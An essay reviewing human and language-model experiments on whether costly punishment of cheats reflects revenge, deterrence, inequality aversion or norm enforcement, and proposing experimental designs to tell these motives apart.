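The economist Thomas Schelling asked how a threatener could ensure that it would retaliate. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, trace the modern theory of emotional commitment to his idea that players can gain by limiting their own choices. A defender could give control of its weapons to a machine that retaliates automatically, or to people known to be eager to punish. The attacker then doesn't have to wonder whether the defender would find retaliation worthwhile, because the defender no longer decides. Brams and Kilgour argue that Gauthier's calculations make sense only when such a commitment guarantees retaliation.

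Anger may serve the same purpose inside a person. The title of Jack Hirshleifer's *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* states the idea, and Robert Frank developed it at length in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In Collins's (2012) summary of Frank's view, anger prompts people to punish a cheat even when, if they calculated dispassionately, they would expect to lose more than they gained.

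Li and Shirado's gift game can show how a tendency to anger might benefit a player. Suppose a player who has been cheated can give up 11 points to remove 55 from the partner, and the two will never meet again. If the player is calm, the partner keeps the 50 points, knowing that the player will not give up 11 for nothing, and the player ends with 50. Suppose instead that being cheated makes the player angry, with a θ of 0.25, so that taking 55 points from a cheat is worth 13.75 points to it. This player would give up the 11 points. A partner who knows this will give, because withholding would leave them with 145 points instead of 150. The angry player then ends with 150 points without having to punish anyone.

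But a hot temper helps a player only if the partner knows about it beforehand. A partner who doesn't know will withhold, and the angry player then gives up points to punish them and ends with 39, 11 fewer than a calm player would. A hot-tempered player therefore needs a reliable way to show its temper, and Reed and DeScioli suggest that facial expressions such as scowls help make threats credible.

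Frank's book opens with a massacre in the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys, two American families. An essay in *Prospect* magazine describes the killings as self-defeating, because they only led to revenge on the killers. Frank's theory is that a readiness to take revenge can benefit people overall by discouraging others from wronging them, even if some acts of revenge are disastrous. It does not imply that the massacre itself did the Hatfields any good.

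Ross and Dumouchel argue in *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) that Frank's theory depends on Gauthier's account of rational choice, which they think critics have refuted. Their objection is serious if Frank needs angry people to choose rationally against their own preferences, but weaker if anger changes those preferences, as in the example above, where the angry player does what it now wants.

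### Why revenge exists and what an avenger wants

McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak (2013) argue in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* that human revenge is an evolved system for deterrence. People who retaliated taught aggressors, and anyone watching, to expect less gain from exploiting them. For this to work, the aggressor has to connect the retaliation with the original harm and expect the same response next time.

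Some of the evidence fits this account well. In one study that McCullough and colleagues cite, the presence of a third person doubled the likelihood that an argument between two men in the street would turn violent, as one would expect if the men were protecting their reputations. In another, men could give what they believed were electric shocks to someone who had harshly criticised their essays, and they chose weaker shocks when they expected to receive shocks themselves afterwards. But this experiment shows only that the prospect of retaliation can deter people, which would be true whatever had caused retaliation to evolve. Some studies also found that observers made no difference.

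People also retaliate when they have nobody to deter. They lash out at drivers they will never meet again, and in laboratory games they pay to punish members of a group that the experimenter is about to break up. McCullough and colleagues explain this as a system misfiring in conditions for which it did not evolve. They compare it with the behaviour of marmots in Colorado, which still run from life-sized pictures of wolves although they have not met any since the 1930s. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory does not require revenge to stop once it is useless.

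The reason a motive exists is different from what the motive aims at, so this theory doesn't show that revenge is strategic. Sexual desire exists because it led to offspring, but people who use contraception still feel it. Wiegman's *Payback without Bookkeeping* makes the same distinction for revenge. Its evolutionary function may be to secure some future benefit, while the avenger wants only to pay someone back and doesn't think about the benefit.

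Wiegman doubts that the original function of revenge was deterrence. The system that McCullough and colleagues describe has to distinguish deliberate harm from accidents, because only deliberate harm shows how little the aggressor cares about the victim. Few animals besides humans have shown this ability, yet rats and many others retaliate. Wiegman suggests that retaliation began much earlier, in contests over territory and other resources. If he is right, human revenge has a different origin, but that may not change what an angry person wants.

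The same distinction applies to a language model. Knowing how it acquired its tendency to punish cheats would not show whether it now punishes only when punishment is useful.

### Telling a committed player from a vengeful one

A player who punishes in a known last round may be carrying out a threat or taking revenge. In both cases the punishment comes too late to change anyone's behaviour. Lewis would call both players vengeful, because he thinks anyone who intends to retaliate uselessly is vengeful, even if they formed the intention in order to protect their country. An experimenter can still tell the two apart by varying what the partner could have known before cheating. A player carrying out a threat punishes because the prospect of punishment might have prevented the cheating. If the partner could not have foreseen the punishment, there was no threat to carry out.

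| Last-round situation | Committed player | Vengeful player |
|---|---|---|
| The player warned the partner, who cheated anyway | carries out the threat | punishes |
| The player can take more than the threat needed | takes no more | may take more |
| The player gave no warning, but the partner could foresee punishment | punishes | punishes |
| The partner could not foresee the punishment and will never learn of it | does not punish | punishes |

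In the second row, taking more than the threat required suggests that the player is probably not just keeping a commitment, but taking only that much doesn't rule out revenge, since an avenger may have a sense of proportion. The amount required also depends on how likely the partner thought punishment was. In the gift game, removing 101 points is about twice what would deter a partner certain of punishment, but the player may be carrying out a threat that had to be larger because the partner doubted it.

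Warnings complicate the first row. In *Credible Threats* (2025), Dufwenberg, Li and Smith develop a theory in which communicated threats work through beliefs and emotions. In their experiment, people were more willing to pay to punish after announcing a threat. They may have been keeping their word, or they may have been angrier because the other player had ignored them. To find out more, an experimenter could let the player send a warning and then, after the partner had cheated, reveal that it never arrived. The partner could not have defied or ignored a warning they never received, so a player who still punished would more likely be responding to the cheating itself. The partner would also have to be unaware that punishment was possible, since otherwise they might have expected it without a warning.

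Uncertainty creates another hard case. Lewis imagines a president deciding how to respond to a large nuclear attack without knowing how much of the country has survived, how many weapons the enemy has left or whether a counterattack might stop the war. Launching one might be a reasonable gamble, even if it turned out to achieve nothing but vengeance. Lewis concludes that real nuclear deterrence is not paradoxical, because nobody could ever know that only vengeance was left. For the same reason, a model that launches missiles in a simulated crisis has not shown a revenge-like motive unless the scenario makes clear that the launch can achieve nothing.

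The hardest case is an agent that adopts a general policy because others can read its dispositions. Suppose an AI agent plays a single round of the gift game with each of ten partners, and nine of them can inspect its instructions before they choose. The instructions commit it to punish everyone who withholds, openly or in secret. Even secret punishment can deter these nine, because they know in advance that they will lose points if they withhold, even if they never find out who took them. All nine give, which earns the agent 900 points it would not have received without the policy. The tenth partner, who cannot see the instructions, withholds, and the agent loses 11 points by punishing them in secret.

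This punishment looks like revenge, since the tenth partner could not have foreseen it and will never learn of it. But it is also part of a policy that leaves the agent 889 points ahead, so it passes Gauthier's comparison with having no policy. The agent could do better with a narrower policy that spared partners who could not read its instructions, because it would keep all 900 points. Gauthier holds that the rational way to deliberate is the one that best serves the agent's aims, so he would favour the narrower policy if the agent could adopt it and partners could read it just as easily. If the exception made the policy harder to read, or encouraged partners to pretend they had not read it, punishing everyone might be better.

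An experiment therefore has to keep the punishment secret and also ensure the agent knows that no partner, past or future, can read its instructions or predict its choice. If the agent still gives something up to punish, a policy of punishing has no present use that could explain the decision.

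## Which experiments separate the motives in people?

People often have several reasons for punishing a cheat, so experimenters try to remove one reason at a time and see whether the punishment stops. Any punishment that remains must have another explanation.

### Punishing someone who will never know

The hidden-punishment experiment by Crockett and colleagues used a trust game with three players. A punisher and a bystander could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied this money by a number from 2 to 6, and the trustee could send back nothing, a quarter or half. The punisher then received another 5 francs and could spend any of it to reduce the trustee's earnings by two francs for each franc spent.

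The 111 punishers, all men, each played 54 of these games, always with new partners. In the open games, the trustee would receive a letter revealing any punishment, while in the hidden games the trustee would never find out. The experimenters also varied whether the trustee was deciding about the punisher's money or the bystander's, and in some games a computer made both decisions.

In the hidden games, the men punished trustees who sent nothing back more often than those who sent back a quarter or half, and spent more on punishing them. A punisher who only wanted to change the trustee's behaviour would have had no reason to treat unfair trustees differently from fair ones. The effect size, measured by Cohen's d, was 0.61 for frequency and 0.74 for spending (0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large), compared with about 1 for both in the open games. If revenge alone explains the hidden punishment,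 the men who paid for it had a θ of at least 0.5, because each franc they spent took only two from the trustee.

Spite and a dislike of inequality would apply just as much when a computer had kept the money. But the men's secret punishment was greater when the trustee had made the decision (d of about 0.6), so these two motives can't explain all of it. The men also punished secretly on the bystander's behalf, which suggests norm enforcement. But the gap in punishment between deliberate and computer-made decisions was larger when the punisher was the victim, and this extra punishment is the result that best fits a revenge-like motive.

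Each man could see that the experimenters were varying secrecy and intention, and may have chosen what he thought they expected. The experimenters also paid out only one randomly chosen game, so a franc spent in any one game cost him less than two centimes on average. The trustee's expected loss shrank in proportion, but people may punish more freely when little money is at stake.

*Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* (Fudenberg and Pathak, 2010) delayed the news of punishment. Its 132 participants played in groups of four that changed every period. Each player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund. Every token in the fund paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens and the group gained 0.6 overall. Players then saw what the others had contributed and could punish them, and each token spent on punishment took three from the player punished.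 Some players learned after every period how much punishment they had received, and others learned only after ten periods.

Averaged over all periods, the share of players who punished was about 12 percentage points higher when news of the punishment was delayed. If people punished to raise contributions in the next few periods, they should have punished less in this condition, because the news would come too late. Players with delayed news also contributed more, 60% to 65% of their tokens compared with 35% to 45%, so they had less free-riding to punish.

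Differences between sessions may explain some of this gap. Only two of the six sessions gave immediate news, and contributions in one of them were similar to those in a delayed-news session on the same day. The design also has no computer-made decisions, so it can't separate revenge from a dislike of inequality. Crockett and colleagues point out that people who eventually learn of a punishment may still behave better outside the laboratory.

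Secrecy reduced punishment in one experiment, but delay did not reduce it in the other. Both results make sense if punishers care whether the target ever finds out, since a delay loses them little when the target still learns of the punishment.

### Taking away the future

Cabral and colleagues studied favours instead of punishments. In each period of their game, a computer proposes payoffs for two players, each between −100 and 100, that add up to at least zero. If both players approve, they receive these payoffs, and if either refuses, both get nothing. A player who approves a loss is doing the partner a favour. A strategic player does this hoping for a favour in return, and should stop when no later periods remain.

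Each game lasted at least six periods and then had an 80% chance of continuing after each one. In some sessions, the experimenters announced the last period just before it began. Players who changed partners after every game approved 19% of loss-making proposals in earlier periods, but only 11% in the announced last period. So about two-fifths of these favours seem to have depended on the prospect of further periods.

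When players kept the same partner for all ten games, approvals did not fall in the announced last period. The players still had a reason to do favours, because they were about to start another game together. An experimenter who wants to rule out future interaction therefore has to separate the partners as well as end the game.

Cabral and colleagues also tested what predicted each player's decisions. Of their 132 participants, 98 responded only to their own payoff, and 26 also considered the partner's. The partner's past kindness had a significant direct effect in only five of the 121 cases they could test. They conclude that people did favours mainly for strategic reasons. Kindness may still have had an indirect effect, because players with kinder partners in the first five games tended to accept larger losses in the last five.

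This result does not carry over easily to revenge, because someone who does favours only when they expect a return may still pay to hurt a cheat. The game also produced almost no visible retaliation. A player who had started punishing a partner would refuse proposals better than ones they had accepted before, but players did this less than 1% of the time.

In *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?*, Johnsen and Kvaløy (2014) had participants meet the same partners again but hid this from some of them at first. A sender could give up to 100 units to a responder, who received three times that amount and could return any part of it. Each sender met four responders once, then the same four again. The experimenters told 102 participants about the second meetings at the start. The other 94 knew only that the experiment had a second part, and learned what it was after finishing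 the first. The table shows the share of responders who returned more than the sender had given them.

| | First meeting | Second and last meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Knew they would meet again | 73% | 34% |
| Second meeting came as a surprise | 53% | 62% |

In the first meeting, only the informed responders could expect to benefit from a good reputation with the sender. The 20-point gap is therefore an estimate of how much repayment was strategic, and it may be too low if some uninformed responders guessed what the second part would be. More than half of the uninformed responders still repaid.

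In the second meeting, when nobody in either group would meet their partner again, the informed group repaid much less often. Presumably some of its members had repaid the first time only to receive more money later, and now stopped. Senders also responded more strongly to a good return in the first meeting if the responder had not known there would be a second, and they seem to have taken it as better evidence of good character. This could explain some of the difference in repayment in the second meeting, because senders in the surprise group could choose more accurately whom to trust.

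Repayment in both meetings was also more common in the surprise group, at 35% of pairs compared with 26%. Johnsen and Kvaløy conclude that strategic reasons for repaying can crowd out sincere ones, although they could not identify how. Their responders could not pay to harm anyone, so the experiment shows how to remove a strategic motive but does not measure revenge. An experimenter could measure revenge by letting people pay to punish in what they believe is their only meeting, before revealing that there will be another.

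### Making offenders harder to catch

Deterring offenders takes a larger penalty when they are less likely to get caught, but their chance of getting caught does not change what they deserve.

Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson used this difference in *Why Do We Punish?* to test the motives of Princeton students. In their first study, 336 students read about a crime and rated how severe its punishment should be, from 1 to 7. The researchers varied how much punishment the offender deserved, for example by comparing embezzlement with illegally dumping toxic waste. They also varied how hard the crime was to detect or how much publicity the sentence would receive, since a widely reported sentence can deter more people.

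The average rating rose from 4.1 for the less blameworthy offenders to 5.4 for the more blameworthy ones. Detection and publicity made almost no difference. The ratings for the less and more blameworthy offenders were 4.09 and 5.34 when deterrence required less punishment, and 4.17 and 5.46 when it required more.

A second study, with 329 students, found that they had noticed the information about detection and publicity but again ignored it when sentencing. The researchers then asked 96 of them to sentence the offender twice more, once as a believer in deterrence and once as a believer in desert. Their average rating had been 3.8 at first, and it was 3.7 when they aimed for what the offender deserved and 4.8 when they aimed to deter. When aiming to deter, they raised the punishment whether or not the crime was hard to detect, so they seem to have understood deterrence simply as being harsher.

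In a third study, 351 students rated preventing future crimes a higher priority than catching the offender (5.5 compared with 4.2 on a 7-point scale). But they did not put more into prevention when the crime was hard to detect, and the sentences they gave again varied only with the offender's blameworthiness.

Crockett and colleagues found a similar gap between what people say and what they do. Participants who punished rated deterrence as a motive at 3.06 out of 5 and retribution at 1.75, even though they had punished in secret. However, the higher a man rated deterrence, the more he tended to spend on open punishment relative to hidden punishment (a correlation of 0.42).

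Carlsmith and colleagues' results are strong evidence that people don't calculate sentences as deterrence theory recommends, but weaker evidence that people don't care about deterrence. Someone may want to prevent crime without knowing that a lower detection rate calls for a higher penalty. The seriousness of a crime also matters for deterrence, as well as for what the offender deserves. Dumping toxic waste does more harm than embezzlement, so a person concerned only with the future has more reason to prevent it.

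The students were also judging strangers in imaginary cases, at no cost to themselves. Someone who gives a harsher sentence for a worse crime may be enforcing a norm. To study revenge with this design, an experimenter would have to make the participant the victim and charge them for punishing.

### Punishment that cannot close the gap

A theft makes the victim poorer and the thief richer, so a victim who punishes may want revenge or may only want to catch up. Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, separated these motives by varying how much money the players had at the start. After the theft, some victims still had at least as much as the thief, and others ended up with less. Theft led to punishment only when the victim ended up with less, which suggests that people punish to restore equality.

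In *Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge and a desire for equality*, Bone and Raihani repeated the game online with 4,912 people and also varied what punishment could achieve. A thief could take 20 cents from a victim. For some victims, each 5 cents spent on punishment removed 15 cents from the thief, which let them catch up. For others, it removed only 5 cents, so the gap stayed the same. The table shows the share of players who punished.

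| | 5 cents removes 15 | 5 cents removes 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Partner did not steal | 4% | 3% |
| Partner stole, victim not behind | 19% | 6% |
| Partner stole, victim behind | 34% | 10% |

The top row gives a rough measure of spite and mistakes, since these players had no theft to punish. In the first column, theft raises punishment by 15 percentage points even when the victim isn't behind, and falling behind adds another 15. Both motives therefore seem to matter about equally.

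The amounts people chose also suggest two motives. Victims who had fallen behind, and could catch up, most often paid exactly enough to make the payoffs equal. Those who had not fallen behind but still punished most often chose the harshest option, which cost them 20 cents and took 60 cents from someone who had stolen 20.

The low rates in the second column are harder to interpret because the same harm also cost three times as much. People who would punish only at the lower price may have wanted equality or had a θ between 1/3 and 1. A wish to catch up can't explain why a few people punished at the higher price.

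This inference is safer with two players than with three. Suppose two players have 10 points each and a cheat has 20. If one of the two gives up 1 point to remove 1 from the cheat, that player and the cheat are still 10 points apart, but the spread across all three players shrinks slightly. Bone and Raihani note that people in earlier three-player experiments could therefore have punished because they disliked inequality in the whole group.

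*Punishment is strongly motivated by revenge and weakly motivated by inequity aversion* (2021) reports a later preregistered experiment with 2,426 people, in which revenge played a larger role. But the researchers wrote in *The urge to punish is not only about revenge*, published in The Conversation, that some people punished those who had benefited from an unfair outcome without stealing anything. The experiments differ on how much each motive contributes, but in both of the later, larger ones, a dislike of inequality could not explain some of the punishment.

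Varying the exchange rate does not rule out the wish to teach as a motive, because thieves who lost money could work out that the victim had punished them and might then steal less from other people. To rule out both motives, an experimenter would have to use a one-for-one exchange rate and hide the punishment from the thief.

### Does the punisher want the offender to understand?

Crockett and colleagues' punishers spent more when the trustee would find out about the punishment. They may have wanted to teach the trustee how to behave, or they may have wanted revenge, since philosophers and storytellers have long treated the target's understanding as part of revenge. In *The Virtues of Vengeance*, Peter French argues that revenge has failed if its target doesn't know what it was for. Avengers in fiction often tell the villain who they are just before killing him, when it is too late for him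 to reform.

Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, tested how much punishment people would give up to explain themselves. They paired participants online to share 50 small tasks for equal pay. One partner had to assign the other at least 40 of the tasks, but the other did not know that no fairer split was available. The overworked partner then learned that both would receive a surprise bonus of $1, and could leave the other's bonus alone or cut it by 50 or 90 cents at no cost.

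Only the 50-cent cut could come with a message, and the experimenters varied what the message said. They divided the 805 overworked partners into four groups, one of which had no message. In that group, 20% chose this cut. The share was 26% when the message said only that the bonus had been cut, which was not a significant increase. It was 41% when the message added that the cut was for unfairness, and 34% when it also said that the partner had made the decision. The difference between these last two figures was not significant.

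Most of the people who switched to the smaller cut would otherwise have chosen the larger one. They gave up 40 cents' worth of punishment so that the other person would know the reason. They do not seem to have been trying to hurt the other person more, because participants on average expected the smaller cut to feel about equally bad whether or not the message gave a reason.

The wish to teach explains part of the result. People who thought the smaller cut would improve the other's behaviour were more likely to choose it. Accounting for this belief reduced the effect of giving a reason from 15 percentage points to 12. Molnar and colleagues conclude that most of the effect came from valuing the offender's understanding for its own sake. But they asked about these beliefs after the decision, so the answers may not show what people were thinking when they chose. If the answers are a poor measure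 of the wish to teach, that wish could account for more than three points of the effect.

They also report very little evidence of purely retributive motives, which seems to contradict Crockett and colleagues. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. For Molnar and colleagues, retribution means wanting the offender to feel bad, so a cut that the offender never notices doesn't count. Yet 63% of people made such a cut when no message was available. They may have wanted revenge, or they may have thought it unfair that someone who had done a fifth of the work or less should earn the same. The experiment can't separate these motives because it had no comparison in which chance divided the work. Punishment was also free, so even a very small θ would have been enough to produce a cut.

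People who punish to teach might also want to know whether the lesson worked. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* tested this with groups of four who each had €4 to keep or put into a common fund. Players could spend money to remove four times as much from another player. Some knew they would later learn whether the others regretted their contributions and how much the others would contribute in future. In an earlier study, punishers reported more satisfaction when the offender sent them feedback.

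Among the 203 players who understood the game, the prospect of this information had no significant effect on how much they spent on punishment. This is weak evidence against teaching as a motive, because a person can want to reform someone without needing to see the result, and the information might have shown that punishment had failed. About 70% of the players also punished no one, perhaps because most people had contributed generously, so any difference would have been hard to detect.

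In a better test, the punisher could always send the offender a reason, but would know in some cases that the offender could never again treat anyone unfairly. A punisher who wants to teach the offender would then lose interest in sending the reason, while one who wants revenge and wants the offender to understand why would still want to send it. That condition is difficult to guarantee with human offenders, who deal with others after they leave the laboratory, but easier with a simulated partner.

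### Do people believe that they will never meet again?

Most of these experiments assume that people believe what the experimenter tells them about secrecy and the future. Crockett and colleagues quizzed their participants to check that they understood the rules, but people can understand a rule and still react as they would in ordinary life.

Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*, looked for signs of such a reaction in people who had not been wronged themselves. In their first study, 120 participants played an anonymous, one-shot game in groups of three. One player divided $10 with a second player, and a third could pay to reduce what the first had kept. The third player also guessed how the first player would choose between money for themselves and money for each of the others.

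Participants who saw someone mistreat another person tended to infer that he or she would mistreat them too, and the more strongly they inferred this, the more they punished. In a second study, some participants also learned how the person had treated them, and their punishment then depended on that. Krasnow and colleagues conclude that people punish on behalf of strangers because humans evolved to protect themselves in small groups, where someone who mistreats others is a likely future threat. If they are right, the men who punished secretly for the bystander in Crockett and colleagues' experiment may have been enforcing a norm less impartially than they seemed to be.

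This account leaves open what a punisher now wants. A victim who inflicts harm knowing it is useless still has a revenge-like motive. But if the victim vaguely expects to meet the offender again, the motive is strategic, though based on a false belief.

Fudenberg and Pathak's experiment counts somewhat against the idea that people punish because they mistake a single encounter for a repeated one. That mistake should be harder to make when news of the punishment will come too late to help the punisher, yet participants did not punish less in that case. A more direct test would vary the true chance of another meeting from zero upwards and ask people to estimate it. If those who punish at zero give high estimates, they are probably punishing strategically because of a mistaken belief. If they correctly say that the chance is zero and still punish, a mistaken belief about the future can't explain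 why.

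## Do models punish when punishment cannot pay?

Researchers have run many of the same games on language models as on people, mostly to find out whether models are cooperative, fair or human-like. Few set out to separate the motives for punishing. We can still use their results to study revenge if we check which other reasons to punish remained in each game.

### Wrongs to oneself and wrongs to others

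Li and Shirado ran their victim and onlooker games, in which the punisher gives up 6 points to take away 30 from the player being punished, on models from several companies. They also used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. In this game, the model stated the lowest offer it would accept.

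| Model | Punished as victim (of 100 runs) | Punished as onlooker (of 100 runs) | Lowest offer accepted (average) | Picked Option A when it meant cooperating (of 200 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 | 10.0 | 191 |
| o1 | 4 | 59 | 6.8 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 196 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 74 | 81 | 7.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 | 10.0 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 100 | 21.9 | 0 |

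In the two punishment games, Option A was always to punish. The last column comes from two other games, in which Option A was to cooperate.

GPT-4o and o1 punished far less often as the victim, when revenge would have given them an extra reason to punish. GPT-4o's refusals are also more informative than its punishments, because the chance of meeting the partner again could only add to its reasons to punish, unless it feared that the partner would retaliate. In the 87 runs in which GPT-4o kept its 6 points, the weight it put on harming the partner (θ in the earlier formula) was therefore probably below 0.2. The same is true of o1 in 96 runs.

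Norm enforcement fits this gap better, although the two games differed in more than who the victim was. A dislike of being behind doesn't explain the gap, because punishing narrows the wrongdoer's lead over the model by 24 points in both games.

The Gemini and DeepSeek models show little or no gap, but this is weak evidence that they are vengeful. Most of them punished so often as onlookers that they had little room to punish more as victims. A punisher gives up only 6 points to remove 30, so a model that strongly disapproves of cheating may punish whoever the victim is. If Li and Shirado had made punishers give up more points, until each model punished in about half of the runs, an extra motive for avenging its own losses might have shown up. As it is, none of the six models in the table punished more often as the victim. Nobody has established why the two OpenAI models held back as victims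 when the others did not.

Gemini 2.0 Flash picked Option A in 396 of 400 runs across the four games, whether that meant giving points away or removing them. It looks like the most punitive model in the table, but it may simply favour whichever option comes first. Some models are very sensitive to order. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), swapping the order of the two actions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with no other change, lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

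The ultimatum game gives a partial check, because the model has to name a number. A player who rejects an offer of *y* points gives up *y* points to deprive the proposer of 100 − *y*. Gemini 2.0 Flash would accept about 9 points and let the proposer keep 91, which implies a θ of only about 0.1. Punishing as the victim in the gift game requires a θ of 0.2 if the model expects no future benefit. The two games involve different wrongs, so the estimates need not agree, but the mismatch is a reason to doubt that the 100 punishments measure a settled wish to harm cheats. A preference for the first option can't explain Flash Thinking's choices, however, because it hardly ever picked Option A in the cooperation games and still punished in 74 runs as the victim.

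In all four model families that Li and Shirado tested, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the version that reasoned at length punished less often when it was the victim. They take this as a sign that reasoning makes models more self-interested. That fits OpenAI's and Google's models, which also punished less as onlookers when they reasoned. But the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished more as onlookers. Self-interest alone would have made them punish less in both roles, because an onlooker gives up the same 6 points to punish as a victim does.

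### Punishing the slightest unfairness

Li and Shirado's prompts left future interaction uncertain, but Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, used an anonymous game that explicitly lasted one round. One player divided 30 points with another, either splitting them equally or keeping up to 20. An onlooker with 10 points could then pay to reduce the divider's earnings to zero, at a price that varied from 0 to 9 points.

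Liu and colleagues compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 model "agents", made by giving different personas to GPT-3.5 Turbo, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishing became more expensive. The models' punishment jumped when the divider kept 16 points instead of 15, then stayed high as the split became more unequal.

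This jump counts against spite, since a spiteful player would also punish people who divided the points equally. A dislike of inequality doesn't seem to explain it well either, because that dislike should grow with the size of the gap. The models seem to have applied something close to a rule that any unequal split deserves punishment.

A divider who keeps 16 points gains one point over an equal split, and the punishment takes all 16. If punishment were certain, a loss of just over one point would be enough to deter the divider, so the punishment is almost 15 points larger than necessary. But the models had no milder punishment available in this game, so the excess doesn't show that they wanted to punish so harshly.

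The models also responded less to the price than people did. There are several possible reasons:

- A model may put so much weight on punishing that even the highest price seems worth paying. Giving up 9 points to remove 16 requires a weight of at least 0.56.
- It may follow a rule about unequal splits without considering the price at all.
- It may not care much about points, which it can't spend.

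GPT-3.5 punished more often when punishing meant giving up more points, so it can't have been treating those points simply as a loss to avoid. For the other models, an experimenter could offer a way to give up the same points for something unrelated to punishment. A model that gives up 9 points just as readily in that case is indifferent to points, and we can learn little from its willingness to give them up to punish.

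If the models understood that nobody would meet again, self-interest can't explain their punishment. They punished only a little less as the price rose, but this doesn't show that their motive was revenge. The divider had done nothing to the onlooker, and someone who enforces norms can be just as willing to keep punishing cheats at a higher price. To test whether models will pay more to punish a personal wrong, the game would have to be run with the victim as the punisher and the same splits and prices.

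In a second study, Liu and colleagues left out a question that had asked participants to report their emotions before deciding. Both people and models punished less without it. The question affected GPT-3.5 and the two DeepSeek models more than it affected people, and affected o3-mini about as much as people. With the question included, participants were also more willing to punish slightly unequal splits and gave less weight to the price of punishing.

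The effect of such reports on behaviour matters for any measurement of motive, whatever they reveal about a model's internal state. An experimenter who first asks a model how it feels about being cheated may produce some of the punishment they are trying to explain. The question might also lead the model to draw on research it encountered in training. *Outraged AI* used numerical ratings to reduce this problem, but *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) notes that the effects of emotion in the ultimatum game are well represented in models' training data.

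### Turning down an unfair offer

In an ultimatum game played only once, rejecting a low offer is a costly punishment that cannot influence later rounds. The responder is also the victim, unlike in Liu and colleagues' game. It is usually hard to tell whether someone rejects 1 euro out of 10 because the proposer was unfair or because the split is unequal.

*GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns* separates these reasons. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 for advice on whether to accept various splits of 10 euros. In some cases another player had proposed the split, and in others the decision maker faced the same choice with no proposer. They also varied the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are.

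At low temperatures, GPT-3.5 almost never advised rejection. At higher temperatures, it sometimes advised rejecting unfair proposals, slightly more often as they became less fair. But it almost never advised rejecting the same splits when nobody had proposed them, even one that left the decision maker with 1 euro and the other player with 9. Neither a dislike of inequality nor random error explains this difference, since either should have led to rejections in both cases.

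This is one of the few comparisons on a model that resembles the coin-flip test. We would expect this result from a revenge-like motive, but also from norm enforcement, because an unfair proposal breaks a rule. GPT-3.5 gave this advice only at settings that made its answers more variable. Its advice depended on whether someone had acted unfairly, but it was advising someone else and had nothing to lose, so the result does not show that it would give anything up to punish unfairness.

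Bin Tareaf tested whether models respond sensibly to a change in what a responder gets for rejecting an offer. He showed 12 downloadable models a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50 points out of 100. A responder who rejected an offer got nothing in one version, as usual, and 40 points in the other. A vengeful responder should reject more offers in the second version, because it can now punish a low offer and gain points by doing so.

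Two models changed in the opposite direction. Qwen2.5-14B normally rejected offers of up to 33 points, but when rejecting earned it 40 points, it rejected only offers of up to 10. It accepted 20 points when it could have had 40 by punishing the proposer. Neither self-interest nor a wish to harm unfair proposers can explain that. We can therefore infer little about its motives from its rejections in the ordinary game, even though each one looked like a sacrifice made to punish unfairness.

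Qwen3-32B had no clear cut-off in the ordinary game. When rejection paid 40, it began to turn down offers of up to 30 but still accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf notes that people tend to reject offers below about a third, and suspects the model had memorised this boundary. Only a version of DeepSeek-R1, the one model in the set trained specifically to reason, put its cut-off where it would earn the most, rejecting offers of up to 37 in more than 95% of games.

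Generosity raises the same problem of interpretation. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, found that some models offered the other player a large share. The models' reasoning showed that these offers, which looked altruistic, reflected the risk of rejection. The models' choices also varied with the stakes and with whether the opponent was human or AI, so an estimate of a model's θ from one pairing might not hold in another.

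### Punishing the players who gave most

Revenge is punishment of a wrongdoer, but some models punish players who have done nothing wrong. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds of a common-fund game with the same payoffs and price for punishment as Fudenberg and Pathak's.

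In the table below, a positive slope means that players who contributed more received more punishment. The last column shows the correlation between how much punishment a player received in one round and how much it gave out in the next.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Slope, all rounds | Slope, first round | Punishment received and then given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
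| 1.5 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

Three of the six models mostly punished the players who had contributed most. People sometimes do this too, often to strike back at cooperators who have punished them for free-riding. Retaliation doesn't explain the behaviour of the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, which punished high contributors from the first round, before anyone had punished them. The 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors at first and switched later. The largest model punished low contributors throughout, as a norm enforcer would.

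Punishing a generous stranger in the first round is closer to spite than to revenge, but it may not reflect any motive. The prompt lists the others' contributions and asks for a number between 0 and 10 for each player. A small model that tended to write larger numbers beside larger contributions would produce the same positive slope. Teo also warns that the slopes changed considerably with the prompt's wording and need replication.

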